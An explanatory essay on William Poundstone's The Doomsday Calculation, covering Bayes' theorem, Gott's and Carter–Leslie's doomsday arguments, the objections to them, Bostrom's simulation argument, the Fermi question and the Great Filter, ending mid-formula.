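# William Poundstone's The Doomsday Calculation on probability, extinction and AI

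## William Poundstone, his book and Bayes' theorem

William Poundstone is an American science writer whose book *The Doomsday Calculation*, published in June 2019, is about the doomsday argument. The term covers any attempt to infer humanity's likely lifespan from our present position in its history, without considering particular dangers such as nuclear war or disease. The physicists J. Richard Gott III, Brandon Carter and Holger Bech Nielsen and the philosopher John Leslie proposed versions of the argument in the last decades of the twentieth century, and a larger number of scholars have tried to refute them. Poundstone recounts the debate and takes a side, then applies the same kind of reasoning to extraterrestrial life, simulated worlds, other universes and artificial intelligence.

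### The author and the book

Poundstone studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Penguin Random House's *William Poundstone*. He has written popular books since the early 1980s, and the reviews in Publishers Weekly's *Books by William Poundstone and Complete Book Reviews* give some idea of their range. *Labyrinths of Reason* (1988) covers paradoxes, including brains in vats and time travel. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992) outlines game theory and describes the life of its inventor, the mathematician John von Neumann, and his part in Cold War policy. *Fortune's Formula* (2005) is about betting and Ed Thorp, a mathematician who made money counting cards in Las Vegas and later worked with Claude Shannon, the father of information theory. Poundstone won an Excellence in Financial Journalism Award in 2011, according to Hachette Book Group's page for *The Doomsday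 Calculation* (2020).

In *The Doomsday Calculation: FAQ*, a post on his website, Poundstone writes that he looks for book subjects in questions that divide intelligent people, and that he spent more than two years on this one. At first he thought the doomsday argument was "completely nuts", a classic paradox in which sound-looking steps lead to a conclusion so absurd that one of them must be wrong. Poundstone (2019) explains in *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, an essay for Vox, that he believed a prediction needed data and could not come from mathematics alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* that nearly everyone suspects a mistake at first, but that growing scrutiny has turned up no simple one. Poundstone eventually accepted Gott's version, which gives even odds that humanity will be extinct within about 760 years.

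Little, Brown Spark published *The Doomsday Calculation* in the United States on 4 June 2019, and Oneworld published it in Britain two days later as *How to Predict Everything*. Poundstone says in his FAQ that the idea is usually called the "doomsday argument" but that "calculation" made a catchier title. The British title better suits the book's digressions, which, according to Simon & Schuster's page for *How to Predict Everything* (2019), cover archaeology, philology, overdue library books and the run of the musical *Hamilton*.

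Hachette Book Group advertises *The doomsday calculation* as the product of interviews around the world, and Leslie was one of the people Poundstone spoke to. Poundstone (2019) quotes Leslie's complaint that "you very seldom get papers saying somebody is right", and adds that controversies get published more readily than trivialities everyone accepts. By Poundstone's count, the people who call the doomsday argument a fallacy outnumber its defenders and are no less distinguished. But if Leslie is right about journals, the number of published refutations is a poor measure of what philosophers think.

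The fullest outline of the contents comes from Leon (2020), a catalogue editor who reviewed the paperback for the bookseller NHBS. Poundstone opens the first half of the book with a short introduction to Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. He then presents two schools of doomsday reasoning, Gott's and that of Carter and Leslie, explains why he thinks twelve common refutations fail, and covers later critics and revisers such as the physicist Carleton Caves. In the second half he applies related reasoning to other questions that nobody can settle by counting past cases: whether we live in a simulation, whether a physics experiment could destroy the universe, whether to fear AI, and whether we are alone.

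### Reception

Reviewers liked the writing more than the organisation. In a review whose opening appears on RealClearBooks as *How Much Time Do We Have Left?*, the reviewer admired the "vivid and subtle ease" with which Poundstone presents both sides, persuading the reader of one view and then of its opposite. Kirkus Reviews (2019) posted a starred review on 23 March, some ten weeks before publication. Its reviewer enjoyed the "steady stream of delicious jolts" and promised that attentive readers will be rewarded.

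The same reviewer suspected that there was "perhaps less than meets the eye", because the answers always come as probabilities. One of the reviewer's examples is a forecast, at 95 percent confidence, that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The upper figure is about 1,500 times the lower, and a forecast that wide can be correct and still leave a reader unsure what to do with it. Publishers Weekly called the book "intriguing, if less than revelatory".

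Leon found the book "a fun and energetic romp" that lacks some focus and structure as a result, and he expected it to disappoint readers who want to learn about Bayes' theorem or threats to human survival. He praised the concise account of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but thought the treatment of cosmic inflation so casual that a reader might miss how strange the idea is. The British publisher's page quotes the "romp" line, credited to The Inquisitive Biologist, and replaces the complaint with an ellipsis. The publishers also quote Gott, who calls the book "very interesting and definitive". Gott is one of its main characters, so his approval is better evidence that Poundstone represented him fairly than that Poundstone was right to agree with him. Neither Leon nor the Kirkus reviewer addresses the book's twelve replies to critics, where Poundstone has the most to prove.

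### Bayes' theorem

The theorem that Leon wanted more of fits on one line:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In Bayes' theorem, H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability you give the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability you give it afterwards. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall, counting both the cases where the hypothesis is true and those where it is false. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(E | H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H | E) × P(E). Setting these expressions equal and dividing by P(E) gives the theorem, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

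Mark Greenberg gives an everyday example of Bayesian reasoning in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books. We see raised umbrellas and infer rain, because rain makes umbrellas much more likely than a clear sky does. In his second example, Jarvis's fingerprints are on the knife. Jarvis would probably have left prints if he were the murderer, but we also need to know how likely his prints would be if he were innocent, which people tend to forget. If he is the cook, they would be there anyway.

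Kirkus Reviews' *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019) includes the standard classroom example of Bayes' theorem. One percent of women have breast cancer, a mammogram is 90 percent accurate, and a woman tests positive. How likely is she to have cancer? If "90 percent accurate" means that the test catches 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy women, the answer can be worked out by counting cases in a group of 1,000 women.

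| | Women | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 10 | 9 |
| Without cancer | 990 | 99 |
| All | 1,000 | 108 |

Of the 108 women with a positive result, 9 have cancer, which is 1 in 12, or about 8.3 percent. The Kirkus reviewer writes "1 in 9", which does not follow from the figures in the review. The reviewer is not quoting Poundstone there, so the number is not evidence that he made the error.

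The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as likely with cancer as without it (90 percent against 10 percent), so the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A second positive result would multiply them by nine again, to 9 to 11, which is a 45 percent probability. North Coast Journal's *Bayes, Mammograms and False Positives* does the same calculation with a slightly weaker test and gets 7.8 percent after one positive result and 41 percent after two. Both calculations assume that the two tests err independently. If a harmless feature of the tissue caused a false positive on the first mammogram, it may well cause another on the second, and the repeat then provides much less evidence.

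The result depends heavily on the prior. If a doctor had put the patient's risk at 10 percent before the test, perhaps because of a lump, the same mammogram result would raise the odds of cancer from 1:9 to 1:1, a 50 percent chance. Everyone in the doomsday debate accepts the theorem, but they disagree about what inputs to use. The 1 percent in the mammogram example comes from counting women, and there is no comparable record of intelligent species to show how often they go extinct early.

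### Price, Laplace and prediction from a bare record

Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, died in 1761 without publishing the work he is now known for. Richard Price, a philosopher and fellow minister, found the manuscript among his papers, edited it and sent it to the Royal Society, which printed it in 1763. Bayes wanted to find the chance that an event's underlying probability lies between any two given values, when we know only how often the event has happened and how often it has failed to happen. He pictured a ball coming to rest at an unknown place on a level table. Someone throws more balls and reports only whether each stops to the left or the right of the first. With each report, a listener who cannot see the table can narrow down where the first ball lies.

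Leon writes that we do not really know why Bayes wanted this. *Has a Computer Pinpointed When the World Will End?*, an article from the Christian ministry Amazing Facts, attributes to Poundstone the suggestion that Bayes was looking for proof of the Bible's miracles. The evidence for a religious motive is better in Price's case, because in 1767 he used Bayes's result against David Hume's argument that testimony can hardly ever establish a miracle.

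The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same principle independently in 1774 and gave it a more general form. He also drew from it a formula for the next case in a series, now usually called the rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace derived the formula by treating every possible value of the underlying probability, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. He then reweighted those values using the record of s successes and n − s failures, and took their average. With no record, the formula gives 1/2. After one success in one trial it gives 2/3, and after ten in ten, 11/12. Laplace famously applied it to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He immediately added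 that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons, so the rule is only for people who have nothing but the record to go on.

The rule also applies to periods longer than one day. If a thing has survived n days, the probability that it survives m more is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), which falls to one half when m is n + 1. A thing known only to have survived for a certain time therefore has even odds of lasting about as long again. Two centuries later, Gott used a different argument to reach nearly the same result for the Berlin Wall.

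Statisticians could do little with most Bayesian problems by hand, so the method became widely used only after computers were available. Poundstone emphasizes this change, pointing out in his FAQ that Google and Facebook now use similar methods to predict what people will click on or buy.

### Self-sampling and the reference class

A click-prediction system learns from millions of earlier clicks, but we have no comparable data on how long humanity will last. The doomsday argument instead uses the reader's own position among all human beings as the evidence E. This relies on what Poundstone calls self-sampling, in which each of us may reason as "a random human" drawn from everyone who has ever lived or ever will. Under the general rule, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist, past, present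 and future.

Leon explains the idea with a raffle ticket, an example that is easy to put into numbers. You buy a ticket drawn at random from a drum that holds either 10 tickets, numbered 1 to 10, or 1,000 tickets, numbered 1 to 1,000, and you think the two equally likely. Your ticket is number 7. The chance of drawing that number was 1 in 10 from the small drum and 1 in 1,000 from the large one, so the draw favours the small drum by 100 to 1 and you should now be about 99 percent sure of it. If you had initially given the small drum only a 1 percent chance, the same ticket would raise that to roughly 50 percent. A ticket numbered 300 would have ruled out the small drum.

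The doomsday argument treats your birth rank as the number on a raffle ticket, drawn from a drum that holds one ticket for everyone who will ever live. Your birth rank is your place in the order of all human births, which is about 100 billionth for people alive now. Raffle tickets are mixed before the draw, but no one shuffled human beings before they were born, so treating birth rank as a random draw needs an argument. Defenders of self-sampling answer that they don't need shuffling, only the absence of any better information about where in the order you should expect to find yourself.

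The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw, and its boundaries are much less clear than those of a set of tickets in a drum. It might include Neanderthals, or only *Homo sapiens*, or only people able to understand the question. It might also include descendants so altered that we would hesitate to call them human. Adding or removing a past group changes your rank, and adding or removing a future group changes what counts as the end of the series. A class of "humans" could end because everyone died or because their descendants had become something else.

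## Predicting how long humanity will last

The simplest doomsday prediction uses only the current age of the thing whose end is being predicted. Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, made one at the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, when he had just graduated from Harvard and the Wall was eight years old. The website Farnam Street quotes his premise that "there's nothing special about the timing of my visit". If so, he was equally likely to be seeing the Wall at any point in its existence. Gott calls this the delta-t argument or the Copernican method, after the astronomer who denied that the Earth had a special place in space.

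### The Copernican method

Suppose a thing lasts for a total time T and has already lasted t. On Gott's assumption, the fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. With confidence c, it therefore lies in the middle part of that range:

(1 − c)/2 < t/T < (1 + c)/2

The time still to come is T − t. At the upper limit T equals 2t/(1 + c), which leaves a future of (1 − c)/(1 + c) times the past. At the lower limit T equals 2t/(1 − c), and the future is (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the past. So, with confidence c,

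t × (1 − c)/(1 + c) < future < t × (1 + c)/(1 − c)

The multipliers for 50 percent confidence are 1/3 and 3, which gave the Wall between 2.67 and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. The multipliers for 95 percent confidence are 1/39 and 39. Gott applied them to *Homo sapiens*, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and predicted that the species would last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more, a range the Kirkus reviewer found very wide.

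Gott published the method in the journal Nature in 1993, and on 27 May of that year he tried it on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in The New Yorker. He telephoned the theatres for the opening dates and calculated a 95 percent range for each show's closing date. When The New Yorker published Timothy Ferris's article *How to Predict Everything* in 1999, 36 of the shows had closed, all within their ranges.

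Predictions with ranges that wide are likely to come true. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, compares the test to checking whether a coin is fair by seeing if it lands heads between 1 and 99 times in 100 tosses. A referee of his paper did a finer check on the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002, working out how much of each run had passed on Gott's date. Gott's assumption implies that about 19 of them should have been in the middle half of their runs. The referee counted 18. The method does seem to fit Broadway shows, but Sober doubts that it fits the Soviet Union, which was about 50 years old in 1969, because it would imply that one in forty repressive regimes of that age lasts another 1,950 years.

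### Where the 760 years come from

Poundstone gets his figure by applying the same rule to births instead of years. About 100 billion people were born before us, so there are even odds that another 100 billion will follow. At about 130 million births a year, that would take 769 years, which Poundstone rounds to "about 760".

In the book, Poundstone calls the number "a median birth-clock Copernican prediction", meaning that extinction is as likely to come before that time as after it. The average is infinite, because under Gott's rule the chance that humanity's future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y), which falls very slowly as Y grows. With Poundstone's inputs, the 95 percent range runs from about 20 to 30,000 years.

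Counting births instead of years changes the prediction enormously. If we count years, the median future for a species 200,000 years old is another 200,000 years. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, justifies counting births on the grounds that the population has grown so much that a randomly chosen person probably lives late in the history so far, while a randomly chosen date probably doesn't fall late in it. That is persuasive if you think of yourself as a random person. But Gott at the Berlin Wall thought of himself as arriving on a random date, and assuming there is "nothing special about now" doesn't settle whether to count births or years.

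The other inputs matter less. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, a 2026 overview, uses 117 billion past births and 132 million a year, which would move the median to 886 years. Its 50 percent range is 295 to 2,659 years. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* gives a single upper limit at 95 percent confidence. We are 95 percent likely to be outside the first twentieth of all humans, so the total should be under 2.34 trillion. At 130 million births a year, we would reach that number in 17,100 years.

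A falling birth rate would make all these dates later, because the forecast is for a number of births. If births halved to 65 million a year, 100 billion more would take about 1,540 years. Bostrom notes that a drastic fall in population, or much longer lives, would make the forecast compatible with millions of years of survival. Poundstone credits the point to Holger Bech Nielsen and adds that population might fall because of a catastrophe that left only a handful of survivors.

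Low fertility could also cause extinction. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) extends the recent five-year decline in the ratio of young children to adults of childbearing age and projects extinction by 2394. Five years is a short record to extend over nearly four centuries. Still, such an outcome would not be very surprising under Gott's rule. If births fell in a straight line from 130 million a year to none in 2394, about 24 billion more people would be born, and the rule gives roughly a one in five chance of that many future births or fewer.

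### Caves's objection and Poundstone's verdict

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Carlton Caves of the University of New Mexico argues that Gott's reasoning establishes something true but useless for prediction. He imagines a large collection of similar things that begin at random times. At any moment, half of those in progress are in the first half of their lives, whatever their usual lifespan. But once you know the age of one, you should compare it only with others that have reached that age. How long those will last depends on the prior, which Gott left out.

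Let w(T) be the prior probability density for a total duration T. Learning that something has reached age t rules out every duration shorter than t and does not change the relative probabilities of the rest. Gott's formula then follows only if w(T) is proportional to 1/T². With that prior, the chance of surviving to twice the present age is one half, whether the present age is a minute or a million years. Caves describes such a thing as having no identifiable time scale. People do have one, and for them the formula gives absurd results, such as a 2.5 percent chance that a one-month-old baby will die before tomorrow and an even chance that a 60-year-old will reach 120.

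The lengths of Broadway runs happen to be close to the prior that Gott's rule requires. The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, analysed Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The most common runs lasted 50 to 100 days, and beyond that the distribution fell off roughly as 1/T^1.7. This explains why Gott did well with long-running shows. For a show four days old, Gott's rule gives a 97.5 percent chance of closing within another 156 days, but the chance based on Olum's data is 78 percent.

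In December 1999 Caves challenged Gott to a set of bets. He had collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so by that rule Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average, with only an 11 percent chance of losing money. Gott answered that he did not make bets, and that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the full list. By mid-2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its age at the time of the challenge.

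Gott had already restricted the method in 1997, in a passage that Sober quotes. He wrote that it is most useful for something like the human race, "for which there is no actuarial data available", and that anyone predicting a human lifetime should use mortality statistics. He also ruled out using it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. These limits resolve the problem of the dogs. They also mean that the 760-year forecast is only for someone who knows nothing else relevant to human survival, and we know quite a lot, including how long other species have lasted and which of our weapons are new. Olum points out that we can learn little about how long we will survive such weapons from the time our ancestors took to develop them. He expects either extinction fairly soon or, if we spread through the galaxy, a very long future.

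Poundstone nevertheless sides with Gott. He writes in his FAQ that he now believes there is no "error" in Gott's version, and that "given its modest assumptions" its predictions are valid statements of probability. Caves would partly agree, since he calls the rule the best bet for anyone who cannot identify a time scale, but he and Poundstone differ over how modest the assumption that no time scale can be identified is. Leon says that the book explains Caves's point but not how Poundstone answers it. Poundstone also denies that the forecast is especially bleak, saying that people who think seriously about nuclear war or bioterrorism may find even odds of another 760 years "pretty good".

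### The Carter–Leslie argument

Brandon Carter thought of a doomsday argument before Gott published his, but was reluctant to discuss it widely. John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Their version includes the prior that Gott omitted, and it has four premises.

1. Ordinary evidence about wars, diseases, asteroids and so on gives you a prior probability for each possible total, N, of humans who will ever live.
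2. You know your birth rank, r, which is about 100 billion.
3. You may reason as if you were a random member of those N people. If the total is N, the probability of having rank r is therefore 1/N, or zero if r is greater than N.
4. You should revise the prior by Bayes' theorem.

You therefore multiply the prior for each remaining total by 1/N, which raises the probability of small totals relative to large ones. This increase in the probability of early extinction is the doomsday shift.

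Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you give the smaller total a prior of only 1 percent. Your birth rank is 1,000 times as probable if the smaller total is correct, so

P(200 billion | r) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

At the present birth rate, the smaller total would mean extinction in about 770 years, and the larger would mean survival for about 1.5 million years. An early end goes from very unlikely to very likely, although we have learned nothing about asteroids or wars. The conclusion still depends on the prior. If you had given the smaller total one chance in a million, you would raise that to about one in a thousand. Leslie accepts this and hopes the argument will make people work harder to reduce the risks.

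The exact birth rank hardly matters in this example, because any rank up to 200 billion gives the same answer. The result depends more on allowing only two possible totals. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, whose criticisms Bostrom discusses in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, spread the prior evenly over totals of up to about two trillion. Taking birth rank into account then lowered the expected population by 43 percent, from 994 billion to 562 billion. That drop is substantial but much less dramatic than the example's jump from 1 to 91 percent.

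In *The Doomsday Argument Is Doomed*, a post he updated to answer a Wall Street Journal essay by Poundstone, the statistician William Briggs objects that people simply make up the prior. He says we can conclude from birth rank alone only that the total number of humans is at least that large. This is a good objection to predicting a date from birth rank alone. It is weaker against Carter and Leslie, who ask for a prior based on actual dangers, and in Briggs's own calculations small totals become more probable once he has fixed a set of possibilities. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about the third premise.

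### The self-indication assumption

Carter and Leslie take your birth rank as evidence but not the fact that you were born at all. The self-indication assumption is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. It multiplies the prior by N:

P(N | you exist) ∝ N × P(N)

Your birth rank then multiplies the result by 1/N, as before:

P(N | you exist and have rank r) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N)

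The factors cancel, so your prior is unchanged for every total number of humans large enough to include you. For example, the odds of 200 billion against 200 trillion stay the same.

| | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| After counting your existence | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99,000 |
| After counting your birth rank | 1,000 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| Probability of the smaller total | 91% | 1% |

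Dennis Dieks raised this objection in 1992, and Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page showed two years later that the cancellation is exact. Olum defends it with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin, then puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If she picked everyone at random from a large pool, she was 100 times as likely to pick you if the coin landed tails, which cancels the evidence from your room number and leaves even odds. If she had guaranteed you a room either way, heads is 99 percent likely. Olum thinks birth resembles the random pick, since nobody had a guaranteed place in the world.

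He also finds the doomsday shift absurd when applied to decisions. A gambler plans to spend her winnings on space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of future people. By the Carter–Leslie reasoning, she should think fair dice less likely to fall in her favour.

Bostrom replies that you could never have discovered that you did not exist, so your existence is not evidence in the way an experimenter's choice is. He also gives an example in which the self-indication assumption has no birth rank to balance it. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom thinks the philosopher's conclusion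 is plainly wrong and that we should reject the assumption that leads to it.

Olum mostly accepts the philosopher's conclusion, but he suggests we could avoid it by lowering a theory's prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. But applying the same penalty to long human futures would bring back the doomsday shift, so he would need a reason to apply it only to cosmology.

### Random sampling and the reference class

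Sober objects to the third premise more directly. Drawing balls from an urn is a good model of an event when a chance process produced it, but he knows of no process that assigns people at random to positions in human history. He also thinks the premise can be tested. If Leslie were right, he argues, the clubs a person joined early in life should tend to fold before those joined later, and there is no sign that they do.

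The clubs are a loose analogy, because the doomsday argument is about a person's place in the full list of members, not the age at which they joined. The demand for a mechanism is more serious. Bostrom gives the usual defence, that a lack of better information is enough, and jokes that nobody is postulating a "time-travelling stochastic stork". A game-show contestant looking for a prize behind one of three doors can likewise give each door a one-in-three chance without supposing that anyone picked the winning door at random. But the contestant knows what the three doors are, and we have no agreed list of who counts as an observer.

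Olum shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten humans are created, if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees, if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. If your reference class includes chimpanzees, heads is 99 percent likely, and if it doesn't, heads is 50 percent likely. You would therefore need to know about the minds of chimpanzees to judge the coin toss, even though you already know you aren't one. The self-indication assumption gives 50 percent either way.

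### The twelve refutations and the present dispute

Poundstone rejects twelve refutations in the book, but neither Leon nor Poundstone's FAQ lists them. Poundstone also quotes Bostrom's judgement that the argument "does not fail for any trivial reason". Bostrom's chapter on invalid objections gives examples of the standard replies, but it is unknown whether Poundstone includes the same ones.

Critics often object that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong. Bostrom agrees, but points out that if everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, nine in ten will be right. Others say we can't learn anything from a sample of one person, but the raffle ticket example has already shown that we can. Some also object that we know far more about ourselves than our birth ranks. Bostrom replies that examining a ball after drawing it does not make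 the draw less random. These replies are sound, but they don't settle whether we should think of ourselves as drawn from an urn.

Bostrom rejects the self-indication assumption but still thinks the doomsday argument fails. He looks for the fault in the way self-sampling treats whole observers and their reference class. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that no such middle position exists, because any view other than self-indication must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

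Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept the shift. Brendon Brewer is a statistician whose conversation with Caves helped prompt the 2008 paper on Gott's rule. He and his colleagues combine the probability that someone exactly like you exists with the probability that you are the one selected from everyone who exists. Being exactly like you includes having your birth rank, so such a person could fill only one position in history, however large the total number of people, N. The first probability therefore does not grow with N, and the second is 1/N. They describe the effect as mild, though it still favors a total of 200 billion people over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000.

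An earlier method by the statistician Radford Neal leaves out the selection step, so birth rank only rules out totals that are too small. Neal objects that with the 1/N factor, the last survivor of a catastrophe would have to conclude that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept that conclusion. They say that any statistical method misleads people with unusual data, and that a survivor would have plenty of other evidence about the past. They object that Neal's method leads back to the presumptuous philosopher problem.

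They also argue that the reference-class problem is only apparent. A calculation for *Homo sapiens* and one for the whole genus *Homo* each include a 1/N factor for that group's total, and the different birth ranks lead to different forecasts because the forecasts are about different groups. This argument works well for nested groups of ancestors, but it is less clear that it helps with Olum's chimpanzees, where the question is about a single coin and the answer still changes with who is on the list.

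## Simulations, aliens and other universes

In his FAQ, Poundstone calls alien life, simulated worlds and the multiverse "perhaps the most significant applications" of self-sampling. The doomsday argument compares us with other humans to predict extinction. These other applications compare us with simulated people, aliens or observers in other universes, and each needs a further premise about who those observers are or whether they exist.

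### Simulated people

Poundstone traces the modern simulation hypothesis to the computer scientist and entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, whose 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* presented it as something physicists could test, perhaps by looking for pixels in subatomic physics. Bostrom's argument, published a year later, does not depend on such evidence. It is about ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation models its own forebears on a computer in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of three statements is true.

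1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run them choose to.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and so, very probably, are we.

Let f be the share of civilisations that run ancestor simulations and N the average number that each of those runs. If a typical civilisation has H people before it reaches that stage, and each simulation contains about H people too, there are fNH simulated people for every H real ones. The simulated fraction is therefore

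fNH / (fNH + H) = fN / (fN + 1)

If 1 percent of civilisations run 1,000 simulations each, fN is 10 and the fraction is 10/11, or about 91 percent. With the same N, the fraction falls below 1 percent only if f is less than about one in 99,000, in which case the first or second statement would have to be true. A doomsday forecast gives the first some support, although 760 years is long compared with the history of computing.

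Turning this fraction into a probability about yourself requires a fairly modest kind of self-sampling, in which you treat yourself as a random member of a group whose experiences you cannot tell apart from your own. The group in the doomsday argument also includes people whose birth ranks differ from the one you know you have. Someone could reject the doomsday argument for that reason and still accept Bostrom's argument.

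The argument also depends on a premise about consciousness. Poundstone remarks that the trilemma "takes strong AI as a given" and suggests calling it a "quadrilemma". Strong AI, in the philosopher John Searle's sense, is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, not merely behave as if it had one. Searle denied this, pointing out that a computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. If he was right, simulated people have no experiences, so anyone who has experiences can be sure they are not a simulated person. Bostrom openly assumes the opposite, which he calls substrate-independence, meaning that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the computation is right.

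Many specialists agree with Bostrom that conscious computer systems are possible in principle. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports a median estimate of 90 percent for this possibility, and the most common answer was 100 percent. If you put the probability of strong AI at 90 percent and keep the figures above, the chance that you are simulated falls only from 91 to 82 percent. But the survey estimates concern what is possible in principle, and Bostrom's argument requires the simulations that civilisations actually run to be conscious.

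Other researchers look for physical evidence of a simulation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, suggests looking for the limits of a computational grid, rounding errors in physical laws or shortcuts that save computing power. Finding none would prove little, since competent simulators could hide such flaws. The review presents Bostrom as having concluded that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated people, but he suggested dividing belief roughly evenly among the three statements.

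*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that our universe is "definitely not a simulation". The argument is that a complete theory of physics would include truths that no algorithm can generate, so no computer could reproduce the whole universe. Even if that is correct, Bostrom's simulators only need to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong.

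### Fermi's question and the Drake equation

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old. Ships travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years. A civilisation with a modest head start on ours could therefore have reached every part of it, but we have found no sign of one.

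In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of them with planets, and n_e is the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets. f_l is the share of suitable planets where life begins, f_i is the share of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and f_c is the share of intelligent species that send out detectable signals. L is the average number of years those species keep sending signals.

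Suppose the terms before L multiply to one new civilisation every thousand years. The Galaxy will then have about one civilisation at a time if they last 1,000 years on average, and about a thousand if they last a million. Leon calls the question of how long they survive "the doomsday argument by another name". The two are similar, but a species could stop broadcasting without dying out, and L is an average over many civilisations, while Gott's forecast is about one.

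Using our own prospects to estimate L therefore assumes that our civilisation is typical. Gott's own paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), gives a reason to doubt this, concluding that we probably have a larger population than the median intelligent species. A random observer is more likely to belong to a populous species, just as a random city-dweller is likely to live in a larger city than the median one. If populous species also tend to last longer, the median species will die out sooner than our own case would suggest.

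### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a "Great Filter" stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across the stars. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) lists possible hard steps, including the origin of life, the first complex cells, multicellular organisms and avoiding technological self-destruction. If the hard step is behind us, we are rare and lucky and, as Centauri Dreams (2013) puts it, can hope to expand into a cosmos largely empty of other intelligence. If it is still ahead, we will probably fail it too.

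For this reason, Bostrom has written that he hopes we find no life on Mars. Suppose you think the hard step is equally likely to be the origin of life or something still ahead of us. Suppose the chance of finding life that arose independently on Mars is 1 in 1,000 in the first case and 1 in 10 in the second. Finding it would multiply the odds that the hard step is ahead of us by 100, raising the probability from 50 to 99 percent. A failed search would lower it only to about 47 percent.

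The life would need to have begun independently, because meteorites can carry microbes between planets. Even if microbes were found, complex cells or intelligence could still be the hard step. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news, since they would rule out more of the steps behind us as the hard one.

Recent modelling suggests that we cannot locate the filter from the silence alone. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) searched for combinations of assumptions under which contact is unlikely. In some, space ages last only a few decades, and in others, so many extinctions happen at earlier stages that advanced life is very rare. The solutions tend to involve worlds where life takes more than a billion years to appear and become intelligent, and where planet-wide extinctions are frequent. But they form a continuum, without distinct clusters that would point to a single explanation.

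Nor can we learn much about how common life is from our own existence. Brewer and colleagues consider n suitable planets, each with a probability q of producing observers. The existence of a particular observer, with all her memories, then has a likelihood proportional to

1 − (1 − q)^n

This is the probability that at least one planet produces observers. With a million suitable planets, it counts heavily only against values of q well below one in a million. By contrast, under Neal's method with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, a person who knew only that she existed would be 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

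The early start of life on Earth is weaker evidence than it looks. Brewer and colleagues put it about half a billion years after the planet formed, 4.5 billion years ago. If λ is the expected number of times life starts per billion years, a formula Brewer published in 2008 gives this evidence a likelihood of

λe^(−0.5λ) / (1 − e^(−4.5λ))

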